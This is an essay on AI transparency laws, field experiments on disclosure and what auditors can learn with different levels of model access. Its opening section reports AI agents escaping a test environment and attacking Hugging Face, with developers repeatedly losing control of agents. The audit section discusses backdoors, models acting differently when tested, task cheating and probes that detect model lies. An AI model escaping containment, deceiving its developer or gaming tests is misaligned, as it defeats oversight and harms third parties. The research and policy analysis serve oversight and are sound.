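### Why the Hugging Face breach went unreported

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Yet the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue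 AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. An event must fall under one of four descriptions.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | How the Hugging Face breach compares |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed cause, but the law's definition of such a risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
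| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Open to argument |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the absence of a report to this narrow definition. The clause on deception had the best chance of applying because it is the only one that requires no actual harm. Whether it did apply would depend on what the test was designed to elicit, whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only got past its barriers, and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI holds most of the evidence on all three points, and it must also decide, within 15 days,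 whether it has anything to report.

The definition therefore leaves out near misses. Aviation authorities collect reports of planes that almost collided, because near misses and crashes often have the same causes. For the most part, SB 53 requires a report only after harm has occurred, even though one of its stated aims is to alert officials to emerging risks.

A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier one. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, wider incident reporting. The new laws in New York and Illinois may not close the gap. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party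 Oversight* (2026) describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical, and a 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to incidents that fall outside those definitions.

### Compliance since January 2026

Companies have mostly met the duty to publish a framework, which is the easiest one for outsiders to check, but whether they follow their frameworks is already in dispute. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times during the year.

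OpenAI replied that it was "confident" of its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project answers that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed that risk and kept the results private, which would raise a question about the duty to publish, or never assessed it, which would raise a question about the duty to follow the plan.

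SB 53 gives the state no routine way to detect violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas dispute fits that prediction, because a small non-profit compared two sets of public documents and took its findings to the press.

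The largest enforcement action so far relies on older law. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced the case. The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance. Bonta is seeking an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If the figure is right, the state learned about most of these episodes through an investigation that began after a victim came forward.

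In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assess SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They support the law but conclude that California must strengthen its means of evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They leave open which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The group had close ties to the people it wrote about. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Their criticism of incident reporting is more telling because they want the law to succeed.

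### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has been tested at least as fully as any other AI disclosure law. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeat violations, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

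The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. However, the posted ratio might give a rejected candidate good evidence for a discrimination suit.

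For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Despite these rates, the researchers could not say that any employer without a posted audit had broken the law. Such an employer might not use an automated tool. It might use one but have decided that the law does not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Or it might be breaking the law. Employers make this judgement themselves and do not have to publish it, so applicants cannot tell the three cases apart. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

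Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The published audits are probably a favourable sample, because an employer with an embarrassing result has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, though the tools may in fact produce results that even.

A regulator with access to employers' records could in principle separate the three cases. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed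 the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Complaints were always likely to be rare, because applicants who get no reply seldom know that software rejected them if the employer fails to give notice. The gap between the department's one case and the auditors' 17 is harder to excuse, because both reviewed the same employers. The auditors found only potential violations, but the department had the authority to investigate them and had not noticed them.

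SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it covers only a handful of large developers, so everybody knows who should have published a framework and a missing one is easy to spot. Incident reports are much more like the hiring audits. If a developer reports nothing to the Office of Emergency Services for a year, it may have had no incidents, decided that its incidents fell below the threshold, or hidden one.

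### The wider trend in transparency

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the model. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

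The averages are not strictly comparable. Companies began submitting information directly to the researchers in 2024, which raised scores, and the 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Still, the results give little support to the idea that companies become more open on their own as the industry matures.

The third edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline, but the law may not change the scores much. The index found companies most secretive about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. SB 53 does not require companies' reports to cover training data or computing power, and the reports it does require address effects after release mainly where they involve catastrophic risk.

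### The case for disclosure laws

Defenders of these laws argue that they make companies' promises enforceable. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A testing method written into law in 2025 might have been outdated by 2026, whereas a company can update its own framework and remain bound by the new version. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers partly supports the claim about enforceability. The Midas Project could allege a breach of law only because SB 53 had given legal force to a company document, but the allegation has so far led to no known penalty.

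Disclosure can also supply evidence for later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. Company reports are meant to ease this dilemma by showing which risks are real and which precautions work. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency". *Regulating the Frontier* and the Brookings article take a similar view, although Brookings also asks whether the reports will gradually become boilerplate.

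*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim turns out to be false. SB 53 strengthens that record by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The argument depends on someone discovering the truth. In the Hugging Face case, that required a victim with the technical skill to notice the attack.

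The lawmakers behind the three state laws do not think disclosure is enough. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) called on developers to agree immediately on a way to slow the race for more capable systems, with outside verification. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, which is a problem for any law meant mainly to gather evidence for the next one. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definition of a critical incident, the summary would probably not include the Hugging Face breach.

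## Does publicity make organisations change?

Supporters of disclosure laws expect customers, voters, journalists or investors to read what an organisation publishes, and the organisation to behave better as a result. Social scientists have been testing this idea in field experiments since the early 2000s, mostly on clinics, politicians and public works in poorer countries. In these settings, researchers could release information in some places, withhold it in others and compare the results.

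### Five premises

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 disclosure policies, among them nutrition labels, school report cards and company accounts. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. When disclosure works, they describe it as an "action cycle" in which people perceive, understand and act on new information, and the organisation notices what they do and responds. A later chapter, *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, applies this cycle to systems in which the public supplies some of the information.

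Slightly rearranged, the cycle gives an argument with five premises.

1. Somebody publishes the information.
2. A person with a stake in the matter notices it.
3. That person understands it.
4. That person can act on it.
5. The organisation changes in response.

In the invented city, the benefits office posts its figures online and a claimant comes across them. She works out that most of the stopped payments were legitimate and persuades a councillor to take up the matter, and the office raises its threshold.

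If each of the five steps has a 0.7 probability of succeeding, given that the earlier ones succeed, the probability that all five succeed is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The chain therefore fails about five times in six, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. A law that made publication certain would raise the probability of success only to 0.24. For the chain to succeed half the time, each step would need a probability of about 0.87. The chain also cannot be more likely to succeed than its weakest step. If organisations respond to one complaint in ten, the overall probability cannot exceed 10%, however well the first four steps go.

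The 0.7 is only an illustration, and the chain leaves out a shortcut. An organisation that expects exposure may improve before anybody has read anything, and then the middle three premises don't matter. The experiments include examples of both broken chains and this shortcut, and their control groups provide the comparison needed to test for counterfactual influence.

### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

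*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reported a result that made many people optimistic about publicity. The study covered 50 rural clinics in Uganda, half of which were randomly chosen for the programme. In the communities around the chosen clinics, local organisations presented report cards on the clinic's performance and held two rounds of meetings, at which villagers and staff agreed on improvements. A year later, villagers were monitoring these clinics more closely, use of outpatient services was about 20% higher than in the control group, and the death rate of children under five was about a third lower.

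Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson found in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (2017) that the gains had lasted four years. They also tested a cheaper version, with meetings but no report cards, which had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the information itself contributed to the gains, at least in that place and period.

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) tested a programme modelled closely on the first one. The main analysis covers 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Facilitators gave villagers and staff a report card comparing their clinic with the district average, then brought both groups together to write a "social contract" of promises. The facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

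After 20 months, quality of care had risen by 0.070 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.077. A standard deviation measures how much clinics or households typically differ from one another. Both increases are very small, as researchers conventionally call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect. The programme had no detectable effect on how often people used the clinics, on child mortality or on the pressure villagers put on staff. The sample was large enough to rule out even modest effects on most of these outcomes.

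Several of the steps between publicity and better care failed. Fewer than 20% of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings. Those who saw the report card learned that their clinic was doing badly, but not whether the staff were lazy or the government had failed to send medicines. Villagers also had no obvious way to punish a bad nurse.

The small improvement in care seems to have come from staff responding directly to the report cards, which they had also seen. The gains were largest in things staff controlled, such as explaining a diagnosis or keeping medicines in stock. The effect on quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who could discipline staff when villagers could not, came to the meetings. This is only a hint that the officials' power mattered, because they were not assigned to meetings at random and the researchers had not planned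 the comparison in advance.

Raffler and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Ugandan trials' results mainly to changes in the country. Under-five mortality was 117 per 1,000 births when the first trial began in 2004 and 59 when theirs began ten years later. Across six trials of similar health programmes, the larger effects generally came from places with higher mortality, where there was more to improve. Six trials are weak evidence for such a pattern, and the first Ugandan trial was small enough that chance may have inflated its result.

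### From plans to results in Indonesia and Tanzania

Archon Fung, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, later helped run another test, the Transparency for Development trials (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2021, *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?*). The trials covered 200 villages in Indonesia and 200 in Tanzania, and half the villages in each country received the programme. In each of those villages, a facilitator gathered about 15 interested residents, showed them figures on how many local women received care during and after pregnancy, and helped them plan a response. The group met six times over three months and received no money or outside contacts.

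A year and a half after the programme ended, the researchers found no significant effect on the use or content of care, on infants' height and weight, or on women's civic participation. Every estimate was below 0.1 standard deviations.

The researchers followed the residents' plans, so they could see at what point the effort stopped. The figures below exclude plans that only involved educating neighbours.

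| Villages in which residents ... | Indonesia | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Planned at least one action | 100% | 100% |
| Attempted one* | 93% | 100% |
| Completed one* | 59% | 83% |
| Achieved its aim* | 44% | 46% |
| Recalled a tangible improvement 18 months later | 41% | 30% |
| Recalled two or more | 14% | 4% |

*From interviews and field studies in 41 Indonesian and 24 Tanzanian villages.

In Indonesia, residents completed an action in 63% of the villages where they attempted one, and succeeded in 75% of the villages where they completed one. In Tanzania, the figures were 83% and 55%. The illustrative figure of 0.7 is therefore not too pessimistic.

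Projects that succeeded did not always add much, either. Some groups planted a garden at the clinic, which was unlikely to make childbirth safer. Others ran education campaigns where several were already under way. Recent mothers in the treated Indonesian villages knew of an average of 5.7 local efforts to improve care, compared with 5.6 in the control villages. The residents' accounts of their achievements may well be true, but without a control group an evaluator might have credited the programme with changes that were happening anyway.

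### Voters with a sanction

Patients in these trials had little power over staff, which might explain the poor results. Voters can remove a politician, so information should have more effect when they receive it. The Metaketa I project tested this idea in a set of coordinated trials, reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019). Researchers planned seven studies and completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. The pooled analysis included 24,007 voters. In the two months before an election, researchers sent randomly chosen voters a leaflet, text message or video about their politicians' record, such as misspent budgets or attendance in parliament.

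The researchers separated good news, broadly a record better than the voter had believed, from bad news. Good news raised the incumbent's support by 0.62 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.95 to 3.19. Bad news, which was expected to lower support, raised it by 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The project could reliably detect only changes of about five percentage points or more, so it could have missed an effect large enough to decide a close election.

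Voters' earlier beliefs about politicians had almost no relation to the official record (a correlation of 0.05), so they had plenty to learn. Yet the information did not change how honest or hard-working they thought the politicians were. How well voters understood it varied greatly between countries. If the third premise fails, the fourth is of little use even if it holds.

Three of the studies also gave the information in public, so that voters knew their neighbours had received it. Bad news still had no effect, but good news had a large one, though one study accounted for most of it. In Mexico and India there were signs that politicians tried to obstruct the release of unflattering information, which is a sixth way for the chain to break.

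### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

The most direct comparison between public monitoring and official enforcement is Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), which studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared the total with what the village claimed to have spent.

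Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending on the road fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. The estimate varied with the statistical method, but Olken put the overall fall at about eight percentage points. The effect was much the same whether or not auditors visited during construction, so the threat of an audit probably caused the fall.

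In a separate random draw, some villages received hundreds of invitations to meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%. But missing spending was only 1.5 to 3 percentage points lower under the two schemes, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The villagers already had a formal veto as well as information. The government paid for each road in three instalments, and it released the second and third only after a village meeting had approved the accounts. In practice, this gave villagers very little real authority. Meetings drew 30 to 50 people, most of them from the village elite, and took serious action, such as demanding money back, only about 3% of the time.

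The participation schemes did work in two narrower ways. Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials. Villagers seem to have known more about the missing materials, so ignorance was probably not the reason. A labourer who complains about missing wages may get paid, while one who complains about missing gravel risks a quarrel for a benefit shared by everyone who uses the road. The comment forms appeared to reduce missing spending by 5 to 9 points when schools handed them out, and not at all when neighbourhood heads did. The heads appear to have given them to people who would comment favourably.

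The audits may have reduced theft partly through publicity. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and most of the auditors' findings concerned missing paperwork. But the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and theft fell most where the village head would soon face re-election. The audit treatment combined an expert inspection, a public reading and a possible penalty, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The audits also made the project head's relatives more likely to get paid work on the road, and the auditors did not check hiring.

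### Restaurants and face analysis

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of publicity that works. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in their windows the grade (A, B or C) from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, that customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

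Restaurant hygiene grades posted at the door meet most of the conditions publicity needs to change behaviour. Customers see the grade before they enter, can understand a letter without training, and can eat next door instead. The owner loses money on every customer who leaves and can fix the problem by cleaning the kitchen and keeping food cold. Inspectors can also close a dirty restaurant, so the grades have never been the only pressure on owners to improve.

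The health benefit has since become doubtful. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the case with better data. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards, and it fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The finding that inspection scores rose still stands, but higher scores do not show that the grades reduced illness.

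The best-known success of publicity in AI began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). The paper tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could identify a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* named the companies, and newspapers around the world reported the results.

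In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the three products and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
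| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved and did better than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because nobody chose the named companies at random and there are no 2017 figures to show whether Amazon and Kairos were improving too. Still, the named companies' error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points in little more than a year, and the unnamed companies' error rates in the second test were close to those the named companies had started with. Publicity is the most plausible explanation for a good part of the difference.

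These products are now old, and later audits showed that the success was narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although the most accurate showed much smaller gaps. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) found that products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google failed more often on degraded photographs of people who were older or had darker skin. The first audit had led companies to fix the fault it measured, but it did not make face analysis fair in general or settle whether software should guess anybody's gender. Microsoft withdrew its gender-guessing feature from general use only in 2022.

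### What the successes have in common

In *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Fox argued that researchers had been averaging the results of two different kinds of programme. "Tactical" programmes give people information in the hope that it will move them to act. "Strategic" programmes also protect people who speak up and include reforms that make officials able and obliged to respond. Fox found mixed results for tactical programmes and more promising ones for strategic programmes, and he used the word "teeth" for what the tactical ones lacked. *The Contingent Payoff of Transparency* (2026) draws a similar distinction for health services. It calls disclosure without follow-up a "transparency placebo", because many patients never see the information and providers can often ignore it without consequence.

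Fox's explanation fits Olken's audits and the hint from the Ugandan officials. But it rests partly on sorting existing studies, and strategic programmes differ from tactical ones in money, duration and political support as well as enforcement. The World Bank partnership's review casts doubt on whether sanctions are decisive, and no regulator threatened Microsoft with a fine over *Gender Shades*. "Teeth" therefore has to include the loss of customers, votes or reputation, provided the organisation expects that loss.

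Publicity can change behaviour where there is competition. Raffler and colleagues cite a study in which Ugandan politicians worked harder once voters were due to receive reports on their performance, but only in constituencies where they could lose. Arkedis and colleagues mention a trial in Pakistan in which publishing schools' test scores improved education in areas where parents could choose among several public and private schools.

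It also helps if people have a personal stake in the information. Arkedis and colleagues note that Indonesian villagers received 26% more subsidy when researchers told them how much subsidised rice the government owed them. Like the labourers with missing wages, each villager was owed a specific amount and knew what to ask for.

How easily an organisation can fix a problem matters at least as much as the pressure to fix it. A restaurant can clean its kitchen, and a software company can retrain a classifier on a wider range of faces without giving up any revenue, but a nurse cannot supply medicines that the government has not delivered. None of the successes required an organisation to abandon something it badly wanted to do. Publicity is probably much less effective in cases that do require this, and few of the experiments test them.

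### From clinics to AI companies

Village trials may understate the effect publicity can have on an AI company. A large developer has business customers, investors, rivals and employees who read the news, and any of them can hurt it more than a Ugandan patient can hurt a clinic. The developer also has the money and staff to fix what it chooses to fix. Many of the trials measured illness or death, which a village meeting can affect only indirectly, whereas a developer can change a safeguard within days.

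In other respects, the trials tested publicity under more favourable conditions than those in AI oversight. Independent researchers often gathered or checked the information, and facilitators explained it to people in person. But AI companies write their own frameworks and risk reports, and few employers post anything under New York City's hiring law. Patients also know when a clinic has no medicine, while a claimant whose payment stops may never learn that software played a part.

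The trials also dealt with everyday, easily counted failings, such as absent staff or missing gravel, so they don't show whether publicity prevents rare disasters, which may have no earlier record to publish. Their results went out of date too. A programme that seemed to save children's lives in Uganda in 2004 had little effect there a decade later, and AI companies change faster than rural health care.

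There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial, but there are enough deployers. New York City could randomly divide the employers that its hiring law may cover into four groups. It could publish a plain-language grade for each employer in the first group, warn the second of an inspection, do both to the third and leave the fourth alone for a year. Comparing the groups' hiring tools before and after would separate the effect of publicity from that of enforcement, which Olken's audits could not do.

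## Model access: what auditors can find out

AI companies write most of what the public reads about their systems. An auditor who can examine a model directly can check those accounts and look for faults that the company missed or left out. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, access raises an overseer's chance of being informed. How much it raises that chance depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and on the kind of fault.

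Much of the current debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of leading models had mostly sent inputs and read outputs. The paper argued that a rigorous audit requires more than this, and sorted other kinds of access by how much of the system they expose.

### From outputs to internals

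**Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. In the invented city, a university could submit pairs of benefit claims that differ only in the claimant's name, and would notice if foreign-sounding names consistently got higher risk scores. One bad output proves that a fault exists, but proving that there is none is much harder because nobody can try every input. If one input in a million sets off a fault, 100,000 random queries have only about a 9.5% chance of including one (1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095). Casper and colleagues therefore consider black-box tests unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

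Some black-box auditors get more access than customers do. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and the option to turn off safety filters as black-box access. With the filters off, an auditor can better tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely declines to show it.

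**Grey-box access** also gives auditors a partial view of the model's internals, often the probability it gave to each possible next word. A model might label two benefit claims "low risk" while giving "high risk" a probability of 2% for one and 45% for the other. With the probabilities, an auditor can see this difference and reach a reliable estimate with fewer queries. The probabilities do not explain why the model treats the claims differently.

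**White-box access** lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the trained parameters) and its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it works). Gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would alter the result, help the auditor search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train the model further on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back.

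A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor could only collect answers that seem neutral. A white-box auditor who found that the model's activations did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would have stronger evidence against this kind of flattery. But the tools for reading activations are imperfect, so an auditor may miss a concept that is there.

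The boundaries between these categories vary between papers. Casper and colleagues count further training as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues place training on the auditor's own data under grey-box access. Because the labels alone are ambiguous, an audit report needs to list what the auditor could do.

### Documents, data, staff and time

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about how a developer built and deployed a system, such as its code, training data and internal test results. This information can expose causes of a problem that no query would reveal. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor with the city's records might discover that the benefits system had been trained on fraud findings that a court later overturned. Interviews with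 staff can show whether people follow the written procedures. But documents cannot establish how the finished model behaves, and a company may leave out embarrassing ones.

Deployment details also make tests more realistic, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The auditor's score for how hard its audits were to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

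Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate resource. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. That is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

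The same paper combines model access, information and time into three access levels. Level 1 pairs black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. Level 2 offers grey-box access and substantial information, for a model much more capable than its predecessor. Level 3 adds white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 days, for when the release decision depends on the result. In January 2026 the researchers thought companies could readily provide level 2, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

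### Access, queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested the usual assumption in arguments about access, that an auditor who sees more will find more. They varied three resources together: the depth of access, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. For each combination, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that did the auditor's job using only what that auditor could see. They measured computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

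| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another | Decide whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
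| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

A larger probe reduced the average error for the fairness gap by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was large enough to use them. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

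A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups, so a black-box auditor can estimate it from outputs alone and mainly needs more of them to make the estimate precise. If an auditor sends the city *n* invented claims, half from each group, and the system stops about half the payments in both, the standard error of the measured gap is about 1/√*n*, which is 0.10 for 100 claims and 0.01 for 10,000.

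Access determined whether probes could detect manipulated answers. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that a probe would score a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters they had, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the input that produced it.

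The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained details of the input that later layers discarded. Together, these bring the total to roughly 0.69, which is still far from reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

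To study lies, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, after an instruction either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are its average scores, with the first worked out from the reported gain:

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
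| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the lack of internal access. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts. The averages combine models with different results. Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could replace access to the hidden layers.

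Goyal and colleagues call resources "fungible" when different combinations of them give an audit of the same quality. If shallow access with many queries works as well as deep access with few, a developer that refuses to show its model's internals could offer more queries instead. This exchange would work well for measuring a fairness gap, but not at all for detecting manipulated answers when the auditor sees only predictions.

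Charnock and colleagues wrote ten months earlier that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", giving backdoors as an example. The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because Charnock and colleagues also accept that deeper access can partly compensate for a short evaluation, and a backdoor is the kind of fault that extra queries are likely to miss. Whether it is fair to trade one kind of access for another depends on the fault, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong has good reason to refuse.

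The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model pretending not to know an answer. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features specific to one kind. A high score on the kinds of lies used in training is therefore poor evidence that a detector would catch others.

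Two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers, and the researchers needed known correct answers to train their probes, which a real auditor may lack. The charts also show the best of 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt would usually do worse. Probe size is a narrow measure of computing power, too. METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, estimated that it spent about $400,000 in free API credits. (An API is a connection through which outside programs send queries to a model.)

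### Searching for a hidden objective

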